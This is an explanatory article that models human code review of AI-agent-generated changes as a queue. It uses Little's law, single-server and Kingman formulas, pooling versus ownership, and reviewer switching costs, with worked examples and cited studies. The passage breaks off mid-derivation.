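# Queueing models of human review when AI agents write the code

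## Code review as a queue

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether it may join the main codebase. The author usually has to wait because the reviewer has other work. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, can now propose changes faster than people can check them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) calls the result a bottleneck. In a vendor-sponsored survey covered in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

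Code changes waiting for human review form a queue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this queue by how often changes arrive, how long each review takes, and how much work the reviewers can handle.

### Pull requests, coding agents and reviewers

A programmer edits a shared program on a branch, a separate version of the code where the edits don't affect anyone else. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. The pull request shows the lines that differ, the discussion about them and the results of automated tests. A reviewer approves the change or asks for revisions, and someone merges it once it has the required approvals and has passed the required tests. Engineers at Meta call such a proposal a diff, and those at Google call it a CL. Here, "change" refers to all three.

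*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model inside a loop. The model can read and write files, run commands and tests, check the results and try again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical product. A developer assigns the agent a task, and it works in the background in its own temporary environment, where it edits code on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Meanwhile, the developer can assign more tasks.

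*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli), which observed and surveyed teams at Microsoft, found that reviews had less to do with defects than people expected, although developers gave catching errors as their first reason for reviewing. Much of the benefit came from spreading knowledge of the code, keeping the team aware of changes, and finding other ways to solve a problem. In *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), an early Google employee says that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Of 44 Google engineers surveyed for the same paper about a recent change, only 2 said that the reviewers' comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review at Google valuable.

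Review also establishes who is accountable for a change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists ownership and organisational accountability among the purposes of review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) counts accountability among the things that do not transfer to a model, since nobody can page a model when the system breaks.

Monperrus thinks all this defends an outdated practice. He argues that agents can meet every stated goal of review more cheaply than people can, and that mandatory human review of routine changes should end because its capacity does not grow with the agents' output. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. His proposal would greatly shorten the human queue, but the remaining changes would still wait for a person, and the same queueing arithmetic would apply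 to them.

### One team and its vocabulary

According to Osmani, code review used to keep pace with coding by a happy accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. A small team of that older kind is enough to introduce the queueing terms. Its figures, and all others marked "own calculation", are illustrative, not measured.

Five developers write code by hand and review one another's changes. Each sets aside one hour of an eight-hour day for reviewing. A review takes half an hour, in one sitting, and ends in approval. Nine changes enter the queue each day, and according to the team's records, a change takes an average of two working days from submission to approval.

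| Term | Meaning | The team's figure (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate (λ) | Changes that reach the review queue per day | 9 |
| Review time (r) | Time a person actively spends on one change | 0.5 hours |
| Review capacity (μ) | Changes the reviewers can clear per day | 5 hours ÷ 0.5 hours = 10 |
| Utilisation (ρ) | Demand for review divided by review capacity | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 |
| Waiting time | Time from submission until a reviewer starts | 15.5 working hours |
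| Turnaround | Waiting time plus review time | 16 working hours, or 2 days |
| Throughput | Changes that complete the whole process per day | 9 |

Capacity is the easiest figure to get wrong. Begeman (2026), in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, insists that it must be based on the hours people actually have for reviewing after their own work. The five developers each have one hour a day for review, and each change takes half an hour, so their capacity is 10 changes a day and their utilisation is 90%. Dividing their combined 40 working hours by half an hour would instead give a capacity of 80 changes a day and a utilisation of 11%.

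The queue can settle if utilisation is below 1, but it grows without limit at 1 or above. Waits can still be long in a queue that settles, because they climb steeply as utilisation approaches 1. Throughput in the table is 9 rather than 10 because reviewers can approve only changes that have been submitted.

### Little's law

Arrival rate, turnaround and the number of open changes depend on one another. The relation goes by the name of John Little, who published a proof of it in 1961:

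L = λ × W

L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average arrival rate, and W is the average time an item spends in the system. For code review, W is the turnaround time, because it includes both the wait and the review itself, though queueing texts often call it the waiting time. In Begeman's example, which fits the team exactly, 9 changes arrive each day and each stays 2 days, so 18 are open on average.

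Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves the law by plotting the number of items in a system against time, over a period that starts and ends with the system empty. Suppose the period lasts 10 days, 90 changes arrive, and the area under the curve is 180 change-days (own calculation). Dividing the area by the 10 days gives the average number of open changes, 18. Dividing it by the 90 changes gives the average time each one spent in the system, 2 days. The arrival rate is 90 ÷ 10 = 9 changes per day, and 9 × 2 = 18. The arrival rate times the average time must equal the average number open because both averages come from the same area. They share that area for what Little calls a simple physical reason, which is that an item counted in the queue is also accumulating waiting time at that moment.

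Little's law holds regardless of how many reviewers there are, in what order they take the changes, or how much one review differs from the next. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, stress how few assumptions the law needs, which is why any two of its quantities give the third. In their example, a student receives 50 e-mails a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 in her inbox. Dividing 150 by 50 shows that she takes 3 days to reply on average, without timing any messages. A team lead can calculate how long pull requests stay open in the same way, from the average number open and the rate at which new ones arrive.

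The law also holds for parts of a system. The team's changes spend 15.5 of their 16 working hours waiting, so of the 18 open changes, about 17.4 are waiting and about 0.6 are being reviewed (own calculation).

Little's law needs some care when a queue is not steady. Little and Graves ask for a period over which the backlog is about as large at the end as at the start and its average age does not drift. The second condition is easy to overlook. In their example, a shop always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays 50 weeks. But one in ten of the dolls that arrive has a mauve hat, and customers hardly ever buy those. After five years, dolls with mauve hats make up about half the stock, the others sell in well under 50 weeks, and the figure of 50 describes neither kind. The same can happen in a review queue if reviewers keep picking the small, pleasant changes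 and leave a 3,000-line one waiting.

The law is also not enough to make predictions by itself. The team's two-day figure came from its records. Predicting it would take not only the capacity and arrival rate but also assumptions about how irregularly work arrives and how much reviews vary.

### Why faster writing need not raise output

The five developers start using coding agents, and 15 changes a day reach the queue instead of 9. Each review still takes half an hour and each developer still spends an hour a day reviewing, so the team can review and ship only 10 changes a day. Utilisation is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, and the backlog grows by 5 changes a day (own calculation).

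Output rose from 9 to 10 changes a day as the agents used up the spare review capacity. After that, faster writing adds nothing to output. If the agents doubled their pace to 30 changes a day, the team would still ship 10 and the backlog would grow by 20 a day. One more hour of reviewing a day would let the team ship 12. Under the bottleneck rule, the throughput of a series of steps cannot exceed the capacity of the slowest one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) traces this rule to Eliyahu Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, a school of factory management, and applies it to code generation and review. Begeman adds that speeding up only one stage moves the inventory to the next handoff. Once review was fast enough, work would pile up at testing or deployment if either turned out to be the next-slowest step.

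If 15 changes arrive each working day and reviewers complete 10, a queue that starts empty will hold 100 changes after 20 working days. A change submitted then will wait 10 working days for a reviewer if the team takes changes in order (own calculation). A lead who watched only throughput would miss the growing backlog, because throughput would stay at 10 a day all month. Applying Little's law carelessly would also understate the wait. Dividing the month's average backlog of 50 by the 15 daily arrivals gives 3.3 days, but the changes submitted that month will eventually wait 5 days on average, because much of their waiting happens after the month ends.

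At 15 changes a day, the developers can keep up by reviewing more, since they no longer write code by hand. An hour and a half each would only match the arrivals, leaving utilisation at 1, but two hours each would raise capacity to 20 changes a day and lower utilisation to 0.75 (own calculation). Even at eight hours each, though, the five developers could clear only 80 changes a day, and the agents have no comparable ceiling. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal theory from what programmers write about review in blogs and on Reddit. They found both this response and a more common one, reading less carefully. Skimming raises capacity by shortening review time, but reviewers miss more errors. A team therefore partly chooses its capacity, and the bottleneck rule holds at whatever level it chooses, as long as every change actually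 goes through review.

### Amdahl's law

The bottleneck rule concerns changes per day. A related rule from computing concerns the time that one job takes. In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl observed that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Suppose a change takes the team 3.5 hours to write by hand and half an hour to review, 4 hours in all, so that p is 0.875. An agent that writes ten times faster cuts the writing to 21 minutes and the total to 51 minutes, a speed-up of 4.7. Even if the agent wrote instantly, the half hour of review would remain, which would limit the speed-up to 8 (own calculation).

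An eightfold speed-up is far too optimistic, because Amdahl's law counts only the work, and the change also waits 15.5 hours for a reviewer. With the wait included, the time from first line to approval falls from 19.5 working hours to 16.35, so the speed-up is about 1.2 rather than 4.7. This assumes the wait stays the same, but it will grow if the agents also send more changes into the queue.

Teams with coding agents will probably take on more work rather than finish the same work sooner. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a January 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, bases this prediction on computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people given a faster machine take on a larger problem instead of running the old one in less time. The post predicts that teams will add agents until human coordination becomes the limit.

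The formula also omits variability, since it assigns each stage one fixed duration. In practice, changes arrive in bunches and a three-hour review holds up everything behind it, so two teams with the same averages can have very different waits.

### Effort, elapsed time and the two meanings of "review speed"

The five-person team spends half an hour on a change that takes 16 working hours to get through review. At Google, before coding agents, the gap was narrower. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median developer reviewed 4 changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week doing it, which is very roughly 40 minutes a change (own calculation, dividing one median by another). The median change took just under 4 hours to pass the entire process. That figure includes the time authors spent revising their code, whereas the team's 16 hours include no revision time because it reviews each change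 in a single sitting.

"Faster review" can mean that a reviewer starts on a change sooner or spends less time on it. Meta (2022) measures the two separately. "Time In Review" is the total time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at it. The company set out to reduce the first and monitored the second, because a drop in Eyeball Time would suggest that people were approving changes without reading them. Google's guidance for its engineers, *Speed of Code Reviews*, also means response time when it asks for speed. It allows at most one business day for a response, and it asks reviewers to spend long enough on a change to be certain that it meets the company's standards.

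Reviewing faster and getting to changes sooner affect different quantities in the table. If the team cut its review time from 30 minutes to 20, capacity would rise from 10 changes a day to 15 (own calculation). Getting to changes sooner leaves capacity at 10, because the team still spends five hours a day reviewing at 30 minutes a change. It can shorten the wait a good deal while the team has spare capacity, since changes then wait mainly because nobody has looked at the list, but at 15 arrivals a day it cannot stop the backlog from growing. Google's guidance lets a busy reviewer reply with a short note saying when the review will happen. The note is useful to the author and may well arrive within the business day, but it doesn't remove the change from the queue.

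## Why waits rise steeply when reviewers are nearly fully booked

Reviewers with time to spare still have a queue, because changes arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 9.5. If the changes arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day to review, the team would finish each one before the next arrived. With irregular arrivals and reviews of varying length, each change can easily take two days from arrival to the end of its review.

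### The simplest queue

The usual first model is a single-server queue, which treats the team as one reviewer who takes changes one at a time and clears μ of them a day. The time per change, r, is then 1 ÷ μ days. The five developers in the earlier example each need half an hour for a review, but together they can finish ten per working day, so r is 0.1 days. Changes arrive at random, so one is equally likely to arrive in any minute, regardless of when earlier ones came. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common, long ones are rare, and the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much is left.

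A new change finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of them needs another r on average, including the one under review, because of the exponential distribution. The new change then needs r of its own, so its turnaround is

W = L × r + r

Little's law gives L = λ × W. Substituting that and solving for W leads to

W = r ÷ (1 − ρ) = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Turnaround in days is one divided by spare capacity in changes per day. Begeman applies this to a team that can clear 10 changes a day. Before coding agents, the team receives 7 a day, so its spare capacity is 3 and turnaround is a third of a day. With agents, it receives 9.5, so spare capacity falls to 0.5 and turnaround rises to 2 days. By Little's law, the number of open changes rises from about 2.3 to 19. A 36% increase in arrivals therefore increases turnaround sixfold and open changes about eightfold.

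| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Turnaround in days | Open changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 (Begeman, before agents) | 0.7 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 (Begeman, with agents) | 0.95 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 99 |

The rows without Begeman's name are own calculations with the same formula and the same capacity of 10.

Begeman suggests treating sustained utilisation above about 85% as an early warning. Halving the spare capacity doubles the turnaround at any level of utilisation, so the curve has no sudden bend at 85% or elsewhere. But the busier the team, the fewer extra changes it takes to double the turnaround. For a team that can review 10 changes a day, it would take 2.5 more a day if 5 were arriving, but only 0.25 more if 9.5 were arriving (own calculation).

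All these figures are long-run averages, and a busy queue takes a long time to reach them. If the team with 9.5 arrivals a day starts with no backlog, its average backlog reaches only about 60% of the long-run figure of 19 changes after 20 working days, and about 80% after 60 (own calculation, using a standard approximation for busy queues). The backlog may therefore keep growing for months after arrivals level off.

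Something like this happened at the company Assembled. Its technology chief, Wang (2026), reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that after adopting coding agents, engineers wrote more changes but merged only slightly more, while the median time to first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. These numbers fit the formula but don't really test it, because Wang doesn't give utilisation. If utilisation had passed 1, the queue would have kept growing, and the numbers could have looked the same for a while.

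### Uneven review times

At 9 arrivals a day the formula gives a turnaround of one day, but the five developers' records show two. Reviews that vary more than the exponential distribution allows are one possible reason. Felix Pollaczek in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchine in 1932 worked out the average wait for any distribution of review times:

waiting time = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × r

c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. The formula gives only the wait, so turnaround is the wait plus r. The model still has one server and random arrivals.

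The factor with c² comes from the review in progress when a change arrives. Suppose half of all reviews take 10 minutes and half take 110, an average of 60. Reviewers then spend 110 of every 120 reviewing minutes on the long ones, so a change that arrives while they are busy nearly always arrives during a long one. On average, the review in progress has 51 minutes left, compared with 30 if every review took 60 minutes (own calculation).

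When utilisation is 0.95 and r is 0.1 days, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) is 19. A c² of 1 gives a wait of 19 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.9 days, and a c² of 3 gives 19 × 2 × 0.1 = 3.8 days. If all reviews took the same time, the wait would be 0.95 days.

A team could easily have a c² of 3. If its reviews average half an hour, this happens when nine changes in ten take 13 minutes and the tenth takes about three hours (own calculation). The team's average review time and utilisation would look ordinary, but its changes would wait twice as long. Missed errors that return as rework make the workload even more uneven. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) focuses mainly on this effect.

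### Agents that submit in bursts

In 1961 John Kingman published an approximation that does without random arrivals:

waiting time ≈ ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + c²) ÷ 2 × r

The new term, cₐ², measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are, just as c² measures how uneven the lengths of reviews are. It is 1 for random arrivals, which gives the previous formula, and 0 for perfectly regular ones. The approximation becomes exact as utilisation approaches 1, and Bartolucci and Vivo consider it reasonably accurate at moderate utilisation too.

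Someone who writes code by hand submits changes hours apart, but someone who starts five agents at once may submit five changes together. If changes always arrive in groups of five, with the groups coming at random and the average still 9.5 changes a day, the wait at a capacity of 10 and a c² of 1 rises from 1.9 days to 5.9 (own calculation). Only 0.2 days of that is spent waiting behind other changes from the same group. The rest builds up because groups sometimes arrive close together, and a team with half a change of spare capacity a day needs ten days to work off five extra changes.

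Bartolucci and Vivo advise measuring cₐ² from the gaps between arrivals, but this can mislead when agents write the code. In the example, the gaps have a cₐ² of 9, for which Kingman's formula gives a wait of 9.5 days, far too long. The formula applies to independent gaps, and here four gaps of zero always follow each long one. It is better to count the arrivals in many equal periods and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. That gives a cₐ² of 5 and a wait of 5.7 days, close to the correct 5.9 (own calculation).

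The five developers' changes wait 1.9 days, while the simplest queue predicts 0.9. Kingman's formula can also account for this longer wait if cₐ² and c² add up to about 4.2 rather than 2 (own calculation), which is plausible for a team with a few very long reviews and changes that sometimes arrive in bunches. But the wait may also be longer because nobody looks at the list for most of the day, which none of these formulas covers.

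### How a long queue adds to its own load

In the formulas so far, arrival rates and review times don't depend on the length of the queue. Begeman argues that a long queue changes both. While authors wait, they start other branches, which join the same queue. They also send larger changes, because there is little point in splitting up work if review takes three days anyway. The main codebase moves on in the meantime, so authors have to resolve conflicts and reviewers have to look again. Hurried reviewers also approve faulty code, and the bug fixes later need review too. In his view, each of these effects raises utilisation, which lengthens the wait further, so a team can go from fine to permanent crisis within weeks without anyone having made a bad decision.

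Stale code is the clearest example of how waiting creates more work. Suppose a team can review 10 fresh changes a day, and each day of turnaround adds 2% to the time a change takes to review. At 9 arrivals a day, turnaround settles at 1.4 days, compared with 1 day under the simple formula that ignores staleness. At 9.1 arrivals, it settles at 1.8 days. At 9.2, it never settles, because the extra work uses up the remaining capacity, while the simple formula still gives 1.25 days (own calculation, assuming every change waits the average time). The 2% is invented, but even a small effect can move the breaking point well below a nominal utilisation of 1.

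Larger changes can lengthen waits without raising utilisation. If authors send a third as many changes and each takes three times as long to review, utilisation stays the same, but the wait triples because the review time, r, has tripled. At 95% utilisation, the wait rises from 1.9 days to 5.7 (own calculation).

Parallel branches add less to the review queue than Begeman suggests, because an author who starts the next task while waiting is only keeping up the usual pace. But if authors stopped after each submission until it was reviewed, long waits would slow new submissions and limit the queue's growth. Working in parallel removes that limit, and a developer with idle agents has even less reason to stop. Hasty approvals shorten the queue at first. They lengthen it overall only if the missed errors come back and fixing them takes more review time than the haste saved.

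*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows some of this in data from one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and reviewers approved more changes without comment. Both fit the loop, though agents may write longer changes even without a queue. The evidence on returning errors is mixed. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, but without data from the company's issue tracker it is unclear whether the fixes repaired new code or old.

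Long waits can also shorten the queue, because people may give up or route their work around it. Bartolucci and Vivo point out this effect but leave it out of their model. Begeman's loop also works in reverse. Once utilisation drops, changes stop going stale and authors go back to sending small ones, so a modest cut in load can reduce waits more than the static formula predicts.

### One shared queue or several owned ones

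A team can keep a single list from which any reviewer takes the next change, or it can divide the code among owners with separate lists. In theory the single list is faster, because with separate lists, as *Efficiency evaluation for pooling resources in health care* explains, a customer may be waiting in one line while the server of another has nothing to do. In a set of slides, van Dijk (2021) shows that merging two identical servers into one that works twice as fast halves turnaround from 1 ÷ (μ − λ) to 1 ÷ (2μ − 2λ), where μ is the service rate of each original server and λ is the arrival rate at each.

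Two reviewers sharing one list can turn changes around nearly as fast as a single reviewer working at double speed. Suppose each reviewer can clear 5 changes a day and receives 4.5. With random arrivals and exponential review times, average turnaround is 2 days with separate lists and 1.05 days with a shared one, and the wait before review starts falls by 53% (own calculation). Van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, likewise found that pooling cut the mean wait by over half when all calls were of one type. When the types differed, they found no single answer to whether pooling helps.

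Begeman thinks code review clearly fits the second case. He writes that a subsystem's owner reviews a change in twenty minutes, while someone who has never worked on the subsystem takes half a day and catches fewer problems.

A much smaller difference than Begeman's twelvefold one would reverse the result. Suppose each of the two reviewers knows half of the code, so that a shared list sends half of the changes to the reviewer who doesn't know the code. At 90% utilisation, the shared list loses its advantage once unfamiliar code takes 10% longer to review, and at 22% longer the list grows without limit. At 50% utilisation, the shared list keeps its advantage until unfamiliar code takes 47% longer (own calculation, with the same assumptions). A busy team has so little spare capacity that slower reviews soon use it up. Begeman gives no data for his twelvefold difference, but unfamiliar code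 could easily take 10% longer, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists familiarity with the code among the strongest influences on how long a review takes and how good it is.

Owned queues may have another advantage that the formulas leave out. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a Californian emergency department where, from August 2008, the triage nurse assigned each patient a doctor on arrival, so doctors could see who was waiting for them. Before then, patients got a doctor only when they reached a bed. According to the later journal version, the average stay fell by 17% and the wait by 9% compared with a control group. For a typical patient, the stay was 39 minutes shorter but the wait only 4 minutes shorter, so most of the gain came after a doctor had taken over. Interviews suggested that doctors with their own patients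 and beds did more to move patients through the department.

Meta has run a related experiment on code review itself. Code authors there often ask a whole team for a review instead of one person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that each team member was leaving these reviews to someone else. In a randomised trial with 12,500 authors, they had the system name one of the three best-suited reviewers for each of these changes. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers rushed. Naming a person gives a team part of the benefit of ownership without splitting it into separate queues.

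Ownership can also concentrate the load. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. If that held for the five developers, one person would get four changes in five. With one hour a day for reviewing, that person can clear two changes, and would be fully booked once the team received 2.5 a day, when the team's average utilisation is only 25% (own calculation). In practice such a reviewer probably sets aside more time than the others. Still, the team average can be low while one expert's queue keeps growing, so teams with owned queues need to work out utilisation for each person.

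### When reviewers change their pace

In the formulas above, capacity is fixed, but reviewers can raise it by staying late, coding less or skimming. Song and colleagues review research in which bank employees skipped steps in loan approvals when busy, and restaurant staff adjusted their service to get customers out sooner. Bartolucci and Vivo show that skimming can be rational, since every minute spent on one change delays all those behind it.

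Suppose Begeman's team clears changes at its normal pace of 10 a day when ten or fewer are open, and skims them at 15 a day when more are open. With 9.5 arrivals a day, turnaround is 0.57 days instead of 2, and the team skims about 17% of the changes. With 12 arrivals a day, which would overwhelm the team at its normal pace, turnaround is still only 0.86 days, but the team skims 54% of the changes (own calculation, otherwise with the assumptions of the simplest queue). Waiting time alone would therefore suggest that the team was coping, even though it was skimming more than half of the changes.

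The company studied by He and colleagues coped in much the same way. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. If each reviewer's capacity had stayed fixed, any team that started above 50% utilisation would have ended up above 100%. Longer hours absorbed a little of the extra load, as the share of developers' activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Reading less absorbed much more. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while monthly approvals without comment roughly doubled.

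So reviewers could approve many more changes, but could review hardly any more with comments. Among changes that still got a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, even though the figure for all changes had come down again. The monthly numbers are noisy, and the changes that still drew comments may have been harder. But these changes seem to have waited in a queue with nearly fixed capacity, which people had learned to bypass within the larger review process.

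The precise predictions don't hold for real teams. A team at 95% utilisation is unlikely to carry 19 open changes for long, because its members will change how they work first. Waits still rise steeply for any kind of review the team refuses to make less thorough. Bursts of changes and uneven review times also still do harm, though some of it will be skimmed reviews instead of longer waits. Changing pace doesn't remove the limit at a utilisation of 1. A team that receives more than it can review properly has to find more hours, read less, exempt some changes or let the backlog grow, and only the last of these is visible in the queue.

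## Switching costs and how often to turn to the review queue

The capacity figures so far assume that all the time set aside for review is spent reviewing. But a developer who stops writing code to review someone else's needs time to switch to the review and later to get back into their own work. How often reviewers turn to the queue therefore affects how much they can review, as well as how long authors wait.

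### Leaving one's own work and loading a change

Suppose a developer leaves a half-finished function, reviews three changes in a row and returns to the function. She has to find her way back into it once, however many changes she reviewed. That is the switching cost, s, which applies once per visit to the queue. She also has to work out what each change is for and how the code around it behaves. This work, called loading, happens once per change and is part of the review time, r. Visiting the queue less often reduces switching, but it reduces loading only if some of the changes are related.

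Advice to review in batches tends not to separate the two switching costs. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends reviewing the work of four agents in one sitting, because checking one, leaving and coming back cold takes more effort. One sitting saves three returns to other work, but the reviewer still has to load the context for each of four unrelated changes. The blogger alexriosme is more precise in *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, noting that three results from the same subsystem need one warm-up if read back to back, but that interleaving them with two from elsewhere brings the total to five.

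Grouping saves more time when the list is longer. Suppose 2 changes an hour arrive at random from four equally busy parts of a program, and each review takes 20 minutes, including 5 for loading. A reviewer who sorts the list by part saves about a fifth of the loading time by visiting hourly. Visiting every four hours saves 57% of it, which cuts the average review to about 17 minutes (own calculation).

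### What researchers have measured

Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, came closest to measuring s. They analysed 9,899 programming sessions by 85 programmers, recorded in 2005 by software that logged edits and other actions. A new session began after any gap of 15 minutes or more in the log. Their main measure was "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first edit. Of the sessions that included any editing, 10% had their first edit within a minute, and about 30% had it after more than 30 minutes.

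For 12 of the programmers, the logs also showed how they moved around the code. They started editing without looking anywhere else first in only 7.5% of sessions. They carried on with the method they had last edited in 17% of sessions, and in over a third of those they made an edit within the first minute. So people seldom pick up exactly where they stopped, but they can resume quickly if they do.

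These lags differ from s. The logs don't record whether a programmer was recovering an old task or thinking about a new one, and Parnin and Rugaber suspect that many of the longest lags were spent debugging. They call their values an upper bound. The logs also don't record whether the programmer had been at lunch, in a meeting or reviewing code, and the analysis counts only breaks of 15 minutes or more.

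Later studies looked at what makes an interruption worse. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues (2018), in *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, analysed 4,910 recorded tasks of 17 developers and surveyed 132 others. Most of those surveyed thought that interruptions from outside were more disruptive, but in the recorded tasks, interruptions that developers chose themselves were more disruptive. The study measured disruption by how long a task lay suspended and how many other tasks came in between. Someone who leaves a task voluntarily may stay away longer simply because the task can wait, so the result does not necessarily mean that reviewers, who usually go to the queue of their own accord, are worse off for doing so.

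*Breaking the Flow*, by Ma, Huang and Leach, is one of the few studies to test interruptions during code review itself. Twenty students wrote, read and reviewed code in a laboratory while pop-up messages and visitors interrupted them. Pop-ups that seemed to come from the lead researcher added 164.5 seconds to problems that involved reading code. In code review, only the combination of pop-ups and visitors had a significant effect. With one kind of pop-up, students who also had a visitor finished 30 minutes sooner than those who did not. With so few participants, this is more likely to be noise than a benefit of interruption. Shape of Code's *A paper to forget about* (2024) gives the study as an example of "vacuous research results". Even a firm result would be of little use for estimating s, because dismissing a pop-up is a much smaller interruption than leaving one's own code for a half-hour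 review.

The switching cost also depends on when people leave a task and what record of it they have when they return. Alexriosme cites a 2006 experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted in the middle of a task as when interrupted between tasks. In a laboratory study by Parnin and DeLine, programmers who returned to a task with an automatic summary of their earlier activity completed it twice as often as those who had only their notes. A reviewer who finishes a thought before opening the queue and keeps a good record of the interrupted work will have a lower s than one who responds to every notification immediately.

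None of these studies gives a value of s for code review. The calculations below assume 15 minutes, which is plausible but not measured.

### Where "15 minutes" and "23 minutes" come from

Fifteen minutes is also the figure programmers usually quote. *Programmer Interrupted* says "at least 15 minutes" is the number that "gets tossed around" and that interviews in a 1998 study produced a similar one. Parnin and Rugaber write that the same study observed 15 minutes, and alexriosme writes that it measured the delay.

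In *Interrupts*, van Solingen, Berghout and van Latum (1998) set out to measure how long developers at two companies took to recover from interruptions, but stopped after the first measurement period because it was too difficult. Their figure of 15 minutes comes from the consultant Tom DeMarco, who gave it as the least time needed to recover from a phone call, and they added that they believed him. They did measure the interruptions themselves, which lasted about 20 minutes each. Developers had three to five a day, which took up 15% to 20% of their working time.

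The better-known claim that people need 23 minutes to refocus comes from misreading a measurement of how long they took to return to interrupted work. In a Gallup interview, the researcher Gloria Mark described following 36 office workers and timing everything they did. They resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. According to alexriosme, nobody has found that exact figure in a published paper. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) reported a similar average, 25 minutes and 26 seconds, in *No Task Left Behind*, after observing 24 workers for over 700 hours.

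Both figures measure the time people spent away from a task. In the 2005 study, they worked on an average of 2.26 other things before coming back, and much of that was useful work. Nobody timed how long they took to concentrate again after returning. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, so a few very long absences probably pulled up the average. UC Irvine, Mark's own university, nevertheless posted a *Forbes* summary stating that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". The figure can't be used as a value of s, or even as an upper or lower bound, because it includes useful work on other tasks and leaves out the time people took to concentrate again.

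### How switching uses up capacity

For example, a reviewer who also writes code might receive 2 changes an hour, each taking 20 minutes to review, and each visit to the queue might add 15 minutes of switching. The reviews alone take 40 minutes of every hour, so her utilisation without switching is a comfortable 0.67. Once switching is included, whether she can keep up depends on how often she goes back to her own work (own calculation).

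| When she reviews | Reviewing per hour | Switching per hour | Left for her own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, with her own work in between | 40 min | 30 min | None, and 10 min short |
| One visit every 45 minutes | 40 min | 20 min | 0 min |
| One visit an hour | 40 min | 15 min | 5 min |
| One visit every two hours | 40 min | 7.5 min | 12.5 min |
| One visit every four hours | 40 min | 3.75 min | 16.25 min |

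If she returns to her own code after every change, she needs 70 minutes per hour and the queue grows without limit. One visit an hour takes 55 minutes. The shortest interval she can sustain is 45 minutes. During an interval of length T, λT changes arrive and take λTr to review, so the visit fits only if

s + λTr ≤ T, or T ≥ s ÷ (1 − λr)

With these numbers the minimum is 15 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 45 minutes. The same expression gives the average length of a full round in a polling system, where one server goes round several queues and loses a total time s per round moving between them. As utilisation rises, the rounds get longer, so the server serves more customers per move and can still keep up.

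Random arrivals make short intervals even harder to keep to. A reviewer who checks the queue once an hour finds three or more changes about a third of the time, and three take her 75 minutes, including switching time (own calculation). She then starts her next round of reviews late, with more changes already waiting.

### The best interval between visits

Longer intervals between visits to the queue reduce switching but make authors wait longer. To compare these effects, let c be the value of an hour of the reviewer's time and h the cost of leaving one change waiting for an hour. Suppose the reviewer visits at fixed intervals and leaves anything that arrives during a visit for the next one.

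She makes 1 ÷ T visits an hour and loses s on each, so switching costs c × s ÷ T per hour. Changes arrive throughout the interval and wait T ÷ 2 on average for the next visit to begin. Each then waits behind half of the λT changes in its batch on average, which adds λTr ÷ 2. The average wait is therefore

T ÷ 2 × (1 + λr)

Since λ changes arrive per hour, the total cost per hour is

C(T) = cs ÷ T + hλ(1 + λr) × T ÷ 2

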